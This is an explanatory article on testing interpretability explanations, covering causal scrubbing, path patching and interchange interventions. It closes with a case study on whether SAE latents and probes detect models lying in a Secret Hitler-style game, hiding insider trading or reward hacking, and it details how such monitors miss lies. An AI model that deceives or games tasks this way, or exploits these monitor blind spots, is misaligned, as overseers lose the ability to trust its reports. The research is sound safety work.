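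Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small when it completes a sentence with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until the patch has the desired effect. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong name on average.

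| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All neurons in a feed-forward block | −8% |
| The learned direction in that block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on its output. Copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying only one direction among them weakened it considerably. Most of this weakening disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same test, and the researchers consider it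 a faithful representation of the information the model uses.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as a normal result of how networks spread information over many neurons. Their main argument is that directions everyone considers good also fail the test. In the small network, the obvious direction is (0, 0, 1), which copies h₃. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with what remains moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so this good direction would count as illusory under the test.

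This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, changes the hidden vector to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so the good direction passes. But the illusory direction passes too, because its remaining part rescales to the same vector. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that this reasoning does not apply to a real transformer, where the rotation would have to mix separate components.

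Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. The patch produced a 46.7% reduction but changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same answer, so one can matter without changing it alone. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this point. Directions learned in single attention heads of one layer changed essentially no answers, but a direction learned in that layer's whole attention output changed about 48%.

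Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment is more convincing. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could produce one known answer, and that a learned direction should be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. The two sides later came closer together. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which kept "illusion" in its title.

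### When a part does more than the whole

The dispute did not settle why one direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector has the opposite effect on the output.

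In the small network, this sum is exact. Copying the whole vector raises the output by 4, as does copying only h₃ or only the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Copying the third perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, lowers the output by 4, which cancels the illusory direction's effect when someone copies the whole vector. The same reasoning could also explain the recovery of 1.05, if the latents that Wang, Wang and colleagues removed had been lowering the probability of the answer.

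Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with DAS at 18,221 places in six small language models, and at 16,489 of them the direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as a direction makes the desired answer more probable, even after its effect exceeds that of the real input.

The clearest test was at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state must reproduce the source run exactly. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times the true effect, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the training objective, to target the true effect, the median effect was within 3% of it. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective. This doesn't settle what to call the phenomenon, but researchers can check for such an excess by reporting the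 effect of copying the whole state alongside that of any learned direction.

The check can also fail in the opposite way. At 4,300 places, patching the learned direction had a significant positive effect but copying the whole state did not, even in combination with the most helpful other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Even so, they mean that a patch can succeed at a place where the model passes on little or none of the information.

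### Why success leaves silence unexplained

Even if activating a feature at normal strength is enough to produce a behaviour without side effects, the behaviour may still occur often without the feature. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the effect of patching a component in and the effect of removing it depend on different quantities, and that neither effect limits the other without further assumptions. In the earlier OR example, patching in either component produces the behaviour, but removing either one alone changes nothing.

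Steering with an SAE latent also doesn't test when the latent is silent, because it uses only the latent's decoder direction dᵢ, while the encoder weights and activation rule determine when the latent fires. Two latents with the same decoder direction but different encoders would have identical effects when added at the same strength, even if one fired on every instance of the concept and the other missed most of them. A latent may therefore be silent during most of a model's lies even if adding its direction always makes the model lie. Steering shows that the direction can drive the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out the behaviour occurring without it.

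## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation, including what it leaves out

Showing that a behaviour never occurs without a feature requires an explanation that covers every route to the behaviour, and a way to check that no route is missing. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one such check. An explanation of a behaviour implies that the parts of the model it leaves out don't matter to that behaviour, so replacing their activations should do no harm. The method makes all of these replacements at once and measures how much worse the model gets.

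Causal scrubbing can test claims about silent features. Suppose a researcher thinks a spam filter flags a message only when its "link" feature fires. Zero-ablating the feature when it is silent can't test this, but causal scrubbing can, because it replaces everything else in the model. If some other component can also cause a flag, the filter's answers will change.

### The algorithm

An explanation has three parts. The first is a *computational graph* of the model, which divides it into steps and shows which steps feed into which. The steps can be attention heads, neurons or even single directions, and the last step is usually the loss. The second is the *interpretation*, a smaller graph whose steps a person can understand, such as "does the message contain a link?". The third is a *correspondence*, which matches each step of the interpretation to a component of the model but doesn't have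 to specify how that component encodes the answer. Leaving a component unmatched implies that it is unimportant.

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random and keep its correct answer.
2. Find the components that feed into the output. For each one that the interpretation includes, pick another input at random on which the matching step has the same value as on the reference input.
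3. For the components that the interpretation leaves out, pick any input at random and use their activations on that input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each included component, with its new input as the reference, until reaching the start of the model.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and score it against the correct answer from step 1. The average over many reference inputs is the *scrubbed loss*.

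Step 3 tests whether the omitted components matter, and step 2 tests what the included ones represent. If a component represents only whether a message contains a link, its activations on any two messages with links should be interchangeable. Each path through the model gets its own replacement inputs, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of texts.

Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage:

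loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − model loss)

The random loss is the model's loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means it raised the average loss to the random loss. Scores can fall outside this range.

### An example with four messages

Suppose the spam filter has two components. A is 1 if the message contains a link, and B is 1 if it asks for a password. The filter flags a message if either is 1, and it is always right. The four combinations of link and password request, including neither, are equally common. A researcher explains the filter by saying that A detects links and the filter flags messages with links, so B is irrelevant.

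Scrubbing takes A's activation from another message with the same answer about links, so A's value stays the same. It takes B's activation from a random message, where B has a 50% chance of being 1.

| Message contains | A | B | Correct answer | Errors after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Not spam | 50% |
| Password request only | 0 | 1 | Spam | 50% |
| Link only | 1 | 0 | Spam | 0% |
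| Both | 1 | 1 | Spam | 0% |

Measured by error rate, the model's loss is 0 and the scrubbed loss is 0.25. Three quarters of the messages are spam, so shuffling the answers gives a random loss of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. The explanation therefore recovers (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.375, or 33% of the loss. An explanation that included B's role would recover 100%, so leaving B out lowers the recovered share by 67 percentage points.

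All the errors occur on messages where A is silent. The researcher would have taken A's silence to mean the filter won't flag the message, but the low score shows that something else can cause the filter to flag it.

### Matching brackets

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, trained to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A balanced string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and no bracket closes before it opens. Earlier analysis suggested that two heads checked the first condition and a third checked the second.

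| Explanation | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As above, but for the third head instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

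The first explanation scored 88% even though it misdescribed two of its three heads. The researchers say the score alone would not have shown that the description needed improving. Strings that pass the wrong check usually pass the right one too, so swapping activations between them rarely does harm.

The later explanations scored lower because they were more detailed and so allowed more replacements. The last one combined activations from up to 51 strings in a single run. Small mistakes can then have large effects. The third head detects a nesting error at any position, and scrubbing takes its input at each position from a different string. If each position had a 2% chance of supplying a false sign of an error, a string of 40 brackets would have a 55% chance of containing at least one.

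Even 72% greatly overstates how much the most detailed explanation captured. The unscrubbed model is extremely confident, so shuffling the answers produces a very high random loss of 4.30. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of only 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered on this scale. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) warns that confident models can make poor explanations look good in this way, and suggests using the loss from predicting the class frequencies as the baseline. With that baseline, the best explanation in the table recovers 48% and the most detailed one −113%. The detailed explanation did capture something about how the model works, since its accuracy was 82%, compared with 74% from always answering "unbalanced".

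### Induction

The second test concerned *induction*, which lets a language model continue a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model predicts "ley". In the standard explanation, a *previous-token head* in an early layer adds information to each token about the one before it, so "ley" is marked as following "urs". When "urs" appears again, an *induction head* in a later layer finds the earlier "ley" by this mark and copies it.

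An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its *values* are the information it copies from them. The standard explanation implies that an induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys only on the previous-token head. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this in a two-layer model with attention heads but no feed-forward blocks. The model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers used 0.213 as the 0% mark instead of the loss with shuffled answers.

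Scrubbing only the values recovered 90% of the difference, scrubbing only the keys 79%, and scrubbing only the queries 51%. Scrubbing all three at once recovered only 35%. Testing the three claims separately would have made the explanation look much better than testing them together did.

The researchers then looked for what it left out:

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 35% |
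| Other early heads also pass on the current or previous token | 62% |
| Queries and keys can also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four early heads can also work without any replacements | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The four heads are the previous-token head and three that often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Letting them work normally raised the score to 91%, but exempted them from testing. The researchers then replaced this exemption with a specific claim about what the three heads contribute to the queries, which lowered the score to 86%. They found that the induction heads use information from many early heads, so the previous-token head's activity alone is not enough to predict what the induction heads will do.

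### Path patching

*Path patching* tests which routes through a model matter, without any claims about what the components represent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to its input:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Path patching gives each path its own copy:

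output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use the result of f₀, a researcher replaces x₃ with a different input and leaves the other three copies alone. Ablating f₀ could not have isolated this connection, because it would also have removed f₀'s direct contribution to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction heads in the same kind of model. The standard explanation scored 28%, and adding more paths through the early heads raised this to 49%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 35% and 62% above, partly because the text was not selected for induction. They also use a stricter measure, the average absolute change in loss on each token. If scrubbing raises the loss by 0.5 on one token and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the average loss stays the same, but the average absolute change is 0.5.

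### How wrong explanations pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such cancellation under the original measure. A model adds up a list of numbers ending in 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The explanation being tested is that the model ignores the last number, which is wrong. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, and they expect cancellation to be more common when the model does its task badly.

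Leaving a component that hurts performance out of an explanation can also hide other omissions. Models sometimes have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. If the dataset contains only cases where the rule works, scrubbing these components improves the answers, which can offset the damage from omitting something the model needs.

An explanation can also pass because it is vague. Suppose the researcher explained the spam filter with a single step, "is the message spam?", matched to the whole model. Scrubbing would replace each message with another that has the same answer, and the explanation would recover 100% without mentioning A or B. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, describe an extreme interpretation that copies the model's graph and has every step store all its inputs.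 None of the replacements it allows could change anything, so it passes for any model. A score therefore means little unless we also know how specific the explanation is.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. If the dataset contained no messages with only a password request, B would be 1 on a third of the remaining messages, and the error rate after scrubbing would fall to one in nine. The random loss would be 4/9, so the explanation that omits B would recover 75% instead of 33%. In the missing messages, A is silent but the filter flags the message anyway, and causal scrubbing can find such cases only if the dataset includes them.

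If the messages with links were exactly the messages that asked for a password, causal scrubbing could not distinguish a link detector from a detector of password requests. Both labels would divide the messages into the same two groups and allow the same replacements. This seriously limits the use of causal scrubbing to support a label, because new messages may contain a link without asking for a password, or ask for one without containing a link.

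### More than one explanation can pass

Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C, that all detect the same property, and it answers by majority vote. An explanation that includes A and B and calls C irrelevant recovers 100%, because A and B always outvote whatever value C receives. By the same reasoning, an explanation that omits only A or only B also recovers 100%. Each component is therefore irrelevant according to one of these explanations and relevant according to the other two.

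A pass therefore shows that the model can do without an omitted component while the included ones work normally, but not that the component is unused. *ScrubID*, which describes a procedure for auditing circuits, cites Méloux and others, who looked for this problem by listing the possible explanations of logical functions and small neural networks. They found that explanations could fail to be unique at several stages of the analysis.

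Redwood Research suggested having an opponent try to add details to an explanation. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original explanation left out something important. This would expose many cases of cancellation, since the opponent could add the omitted component. But Redwood had no general way to combine two explanations that divide the same model into different steps.

### Interchange interventions

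Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. *Interchange interventions*, developed by Atticus Geiger and collaborators, also make replacements that should change it. The researcher patches a component's activation, makes the matching change in the interpretation, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of tests in which they agree.

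In the spam filter, the researcher could copy A's activation from a message with neither property into a run on a message with both. According to the explanation that omits B, the filter should no longer flag the message, but it still does because B is 1. Over all 16 pairs of messages, the model and the explanation disagree in the quarter where the copied value of A is 0 and the receiving message asks for a password, so the accuracy is 75%. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same frequencies would agree 50% of the time, so 75% accuracy is not as much better than 33% recovered as it sounds.

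The theory behind interchange interventions is *causal abstraction*, which treats both the model and its explanation as causal models. An explanation is a valid abstraction if intervening on the model and then translating the result into the explanation's terms gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then applying it to the explanation. The full condition covers the intermediate steps as well as the output. Checking it would require knowing how each component encodes its value, so researchers usually compare only the outputs.

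Jenner and colleagues show that neither test is stricter in every case. Interchange interventions reject the explanation that merely stores all its inputs, and they compare outputs input by input, so errors can't cancel in the average. But causal scrubbing gives every path a separate input, which lets it create combinations of activations that ordinary interchange interventions can't. This also means the time needed to compute a single scrubbed output can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

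### Statistical tests of circuits

A score such as 86% leaves open how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit alone and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
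- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

The independence test is the most relevant to claims of absence. If the model without the circuit still does well on the inputs where the full model does well, some information about the task lies outside the circuit, so an inactive circuit doesn't mean that the model lacks that information.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
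|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing docstrings (descriptions of computer code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Three of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models therefore left out relevant information. They were still much better than random parts of the model, and Shi and colleagues describe the three tests as deliberately stringent.

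Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Each test treats the circuit as meeting the requirement unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes it easier to pass. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full model did better on each input, so a circuit that did much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses sample size directly, with confidence guarantees for any score between 0 and 1 that averages over inputs and interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the simplest guarantee requires

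n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. This doesn't allow the researcher to watch the results and stop when they look good. For that, Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them, and a version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one.

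The guarantee covers only the chosen inputs and interventions. An explanation may pass when each component has a 10% chance of being replaced and fail when the chance is 50%. Researchers can search for failures without biasing the estimate, as long as they give correspondingly less weight to the kinds of test they run more often as a result. This is useful for silent features, because cases where a behaviour occurs without the feature may be rare.

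### Use on larger models

Causal scrubbing has had little visible use on large models. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, wrote in a later review that there had been little follow-up because the method is moderately annoying to implement, it makes researchers' explanations look bad, and researchers pay little attention to whether explanations are faithful. Shlegeris thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and said the team gave up interpretability research partly because of the poor scores. A reply to the review cited successes on very small models, including an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic that held up quite well.

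More recent tests of explanations have often used small models too. Asiaee's experiments used networks that recognise handwritten digits and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. *ScrubID* can work with causal scrubbing, but its reported results use only activation patching. In larger models, researchers tend to test particular links, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their experiment didn't test whether everything outside those features was irrelevant.

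The computation required is part of the reason. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls causal interventions the gold standard for locating behaviour in a model but also computationally intensive. AI agents could make causal scrubbing much less laborious to set up. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents designed causal experiments on individual components and stated the expected result before running the code. For causal scrubbing, agents would still need a complete explanation to test, and nobody has one for most behaviours of large models.

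## Case study: silent deception features and models that lie

Nobody has a complete explanation of how a large model lies, so people who want to catch lies look for a sign of deception inside the model. A false all-clear would let a lying model pass as honest. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic gave a reason to expect such a sign, namely that a model may find it very hard to deceive someone without "thinking" about deception. Even if that is right, a feature labelled "deception" may not detect the thought.

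### A game in which lying pays

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*. Players secretly belong to a Liberal majority or a Fascist minority, and the Fascists win if the group elects their leader as president. Each model received a ready-made transcript of five rounds and joined in the sixth as the Fascist Leader, the leading candidate. Two other players asked it directly which side it was on. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but according to the prompt, nobody could check and the new president could pardon offenders. The model would probably lose if it confessed, but might win if it claimed to be a Liberal.

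All 38 models lied at least once. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs instead of politics lied too. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the results show that these models can lie in this game but not how often they do. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials, and two lies in two trials would be compatible with any true rate above about 22%. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that the prompt's instruction to play "ruthlessly to win" also prevents any conclusion about models lying spontaneously.

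### Latents that stayed mostly silent

The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a GemmaScope SAE that has about 16,000 latents. They searched the automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were silent on most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

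The paper gives no activation rates, but a latent that is silent on most lies has a sensitivity below 50%, so its silence can at most halve the odds that the model is lying. The secrecy latent may not be a better detector, because every prompt describes hidden roles and secret loyalties, and the latent might fire just as reliably when the model confesses.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that the latents were also silent on examples from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. Because GPT-4 wrote those lies and Gemma only read them, this result is evidence about how the latents respond to deception in a text, not about what happens inside Gemma when it lies.

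### What the silence could mean

One explanation is that the labels are wrong. They come from ordinary texts that activate the latents, probably passages about deception. The lie "I am a Liberal" reads like any sincere statement. A latent could respond to discussions of betrayal without responding to the act of lying, and "text about deception" would then be a better label.

The game's prompt mentions deception several times, so it can be used to check what the latents detect. If they are silent on those words, their labels are wrong for text about deception as well. If they fire on the rules but not on the model's answer, they detect the topic of deception rather than the act. The paper reports the latents as silent without separating the prompt from the answer.

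Alternatively, Gemma may represent its answer as deceptive without activating the latents. A narrower latent, perhaps one for bluffing in games, could have absorbed the concept, or the concept could be readable at a different layer or token.

Another possible explanation is that Gemma doesn't represent the answer as deception at all. Claiming to be on the other side is a normal move in a game, and the model might represent it as strategy or as playing a part. The silent latents would then correctly indicate that the model isn't representing deception, even though a person reading the transcript would call the answer a lie. Some other models' written reasoning counts against this explanation for those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote that "since the system can't verify, you can lie" before claiming to be a Liberal, but the silent latents were in Gemma, not Gemini.

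A probe could help to decide between these explanations, provided its training examples separate lying from the things that go with it:

| Assigned role | Says "I am a Liberal" | Says "I am a Fascist" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | True | Lie |
| Fascist Leader | Lie | True |

In the game, every lie comes from the lower left cell. A probe trained to distinguish these lies from confessions by the Fascist Leader could succeed by using only the words of the answer, and one trained to distinguish them from true statements by Liberals could succeed by using only the assigned role. If all four cells are equally common, neither the words nor the role alone predicts lying better than chance.

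No linear combination of role and answer separates the lies from the truths either, because the lies fall on one diagonal. If a linear probe still succeeded, that would be good evidence that the model had computed the mismatch between its role and its answer. The labelled latents would then have missed a concept that was readable from the activations. However, a Liberal has no reason to claim to be a Fascist, so the researchers might have to write those answers themselves, and a lie the model did not produce may leave different traces.

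### Steering more than 100 features

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering. They used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE from Goodfire, and chose over 100 features by hand, including features for deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity. Steering strength ranged from −1, described as complete suppression, to +1. In the version with snails and slugs, the model was the leader of the slugs but still claimed to be a snail with deception features at −1. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked on at least some topics.

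The steering result can't confirm the result from Gemma, because both the model and the features are different. It is also hard to interpret by itself because, as with ablation, suppressing a feature does nothing if it was already silent, and may do nothing if other features can support the same lie.

There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying, but the text became badly incoherent. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features behind lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing one damages the other. Raising a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum made the model lie on prompts it had otherwise answered honestly, so this feature could produce lies even though suppressing it did not prevent them. Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", a feature whose label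 doesn't suggest any link to honesty, led to guilty admissions in the style of a public apology.

### Do SAEs make better detectors?

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared whole patterns of SAE activations. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and found that the patterns clustered by whether the model made the trade or refused. They present this as a success for unlabelled latents, but the clusters are weak evidence about deception, because the groups differ in whether the model traded, and a model can trade illegally without lying to anyone. In a labelled SAE, the latents that best distinguished the two groups included "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns".

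A stronger test is to train a detector on labelled examples and score it on new ones. Results of this kind have disappointed many SAE researchers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and deprioritised SAE research. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described the team's broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

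SAEs have done better than raw activations in some comparisons. Anthropic reported in 2024 that, when training classifiers for bioweapons content, SAE features had advantages over raw activations in a few scenarios, although raw activations were a strong baseline and simpler to use. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based probes did better than probes on raw activations when little computation was available at run time. When more was available, it recommended giving the model a prompt about the monitoring task and then probing its activations.

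In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared lie-detection probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B with probes trained on the latents of a GemmaScope SAE at the same layer. They trained both on data that included 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The results below are for ordinary linear probes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer.

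| The model's lie | Caught from activations | Caught from latents | AUROC (activations, latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself, such as being human, on instruction | 93% | 86% | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 22% | 11% | 0.51, 0.46 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity in a harmful context | 32% | 29% | 0.48, 0.48 |
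| Denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task | 32% | 13% | 0.35, 0.31 |

The SAE gave no clear advantage, and both probes missed most lies of three of the four kinds. When the latent-based probe does not detect a gender lie, the odds that there was one fall by at most 11%. The comparison covers one layer of one model, and Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so the smaller differences between the two probes may not mean much.

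Even the 93% is less reassuring than it looks, because a probe can catch most lies by flagging nearly everything. The paper leaves false-alarm rates to later work, but its other figures set a minimum. Wherever the cutoff is, the AUROC is at least

(share of lies caught) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Because the probe has an AUROC of 0.67 and catches 93% of lies, its false-alarm rate must be at least 1 − 0.67/0.93, or 28%. It therefore stays silent on at most 72% of honest answers, compared with 7% of lies, so its silence divides the odds of a lie by at most about 10.

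### Lies unlike the training examples

Probes may miss lies because the activations don't contain the necessary information or because the probes learned the wrong signal in training. Moustafa and colleagues ran a comparison on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B that helps separate these explanations. After the model's answer, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in "No" as the reply, and read the activations at the last token. They trained one probe on the general training data and another on half of the test set, scoring the second on the other half.

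| Kind of lie | Caught by the general probe | Caught by the probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 65% and 34% | 100% and 100% |
| Denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task | 12% and 2% | 92% and 81% |

The two figures in each cell are for an earlier and a later layer. Both probes read the same kind of activations, so the difference comes from their training examples. The activations contained a signal that a linear probe could use, and the general probe mostly missed it.

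This doesn't establish that the signal was deception. A probe trained and tested on one kind of lie can learn the wording typical of those lies, and the same wording might appear in honest denials. Moustafa and colleagues call these results an optimistic upper bound.

The worst result came from the ordinary linear probe on denials of hazardous knowledge. It caught at most 1% of these lies in Mistral. Its AUROC was 0.13 to 0.14, meaning that it scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie in about 86% of random pairs. Changing the cutoff can't fix this, because the ranking itself is mostly backwards. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way from plain fabrications. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect another feature of fabrications, such as invented detail, which flat denials lack. The researchers do think the difference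 between their training and test data contributed to the result.

Probes trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't do best on any of the four test sets. Training on omissions gave the best results for denials of hazardous knowledge at both layers. For lies about the model itself, training on exaggerations was best at the earlier layer and training on fabrications was best at the later one. A developer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't tell from these results which examples to train on.

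### Probes for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three leading open models on three sets of agentic tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. The paper counts behaviour much less serious than breaking into a computer, such as copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

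They looked for an internal sign with a simple method called *difference-in-means*:

d = (average activation on hacking examples) − (average activation on honest examples)

The direction d came from simple synthetic examples of code. To check what it represents, Goodfire looked at the internet texts that activate it most. One describes computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another describes a model that hid information in images to cheat at its task. These texts are unrelated to the synthetic code, which makes it less likely that d is a quirk of those examples. But they are again top activating examples, and they only describe cheating, whereas a monitor has to fire when the model itself cheats.

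Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. This is better evidence because it concerns the behaviour itself, but it doesn't show how many hacks both the probes and the language model miss.

If nobody can check every transcript, the overlap between the two monitors gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both missed. Suppose the probe finds 80 real hacks, the reasoning monitor finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The probe caught 40 of the 50 hacks that the other monitor found, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all hacks, there are 80/0.8 = 100 in total. The monitors found 90 between them, so both missed the other ten. This estimate assumes that the monitors miss hacks independently. Both probably miss subtle hacks more often, so the true number of misses would be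 higher. Because hacks are so common in these tasks, many of the attempts that a probe doesn't flag could still contain one.

### Neurons as untrained detectors

A detector that needs no labelled examples can't be biased towards the kinds of lie in its training data. Shone and Dunlap tried building such detectors from ordinary neurons in November 2026. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a concept, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatically generated description, and the words it promotes in the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

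This way of choosing neurons moves the problem from the training data to the descriptions. The search can find only neurons whose examples, description or output words resemble the concept, so it may miss a neuron that is active when the model lies. Detecting harmful text is also easier to score than detecting lies, because a person can usually recognise a harmful passage by reading it.

Shone and Dunlap had more encouraging results when they compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. The researchers also used neurons to study *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model's failure to answer a question can therefore be as misleading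 as a silent feature, because the knowledge may still be there.

### Describing activations in words

Probes and latents can each indicate only one concept, which someone has to choose or label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, let a language model write whatever it likes about an activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes an activation vector h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only z and tries to reproduce h. Training makes the average of this error small:

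‖h − R(z)‖²

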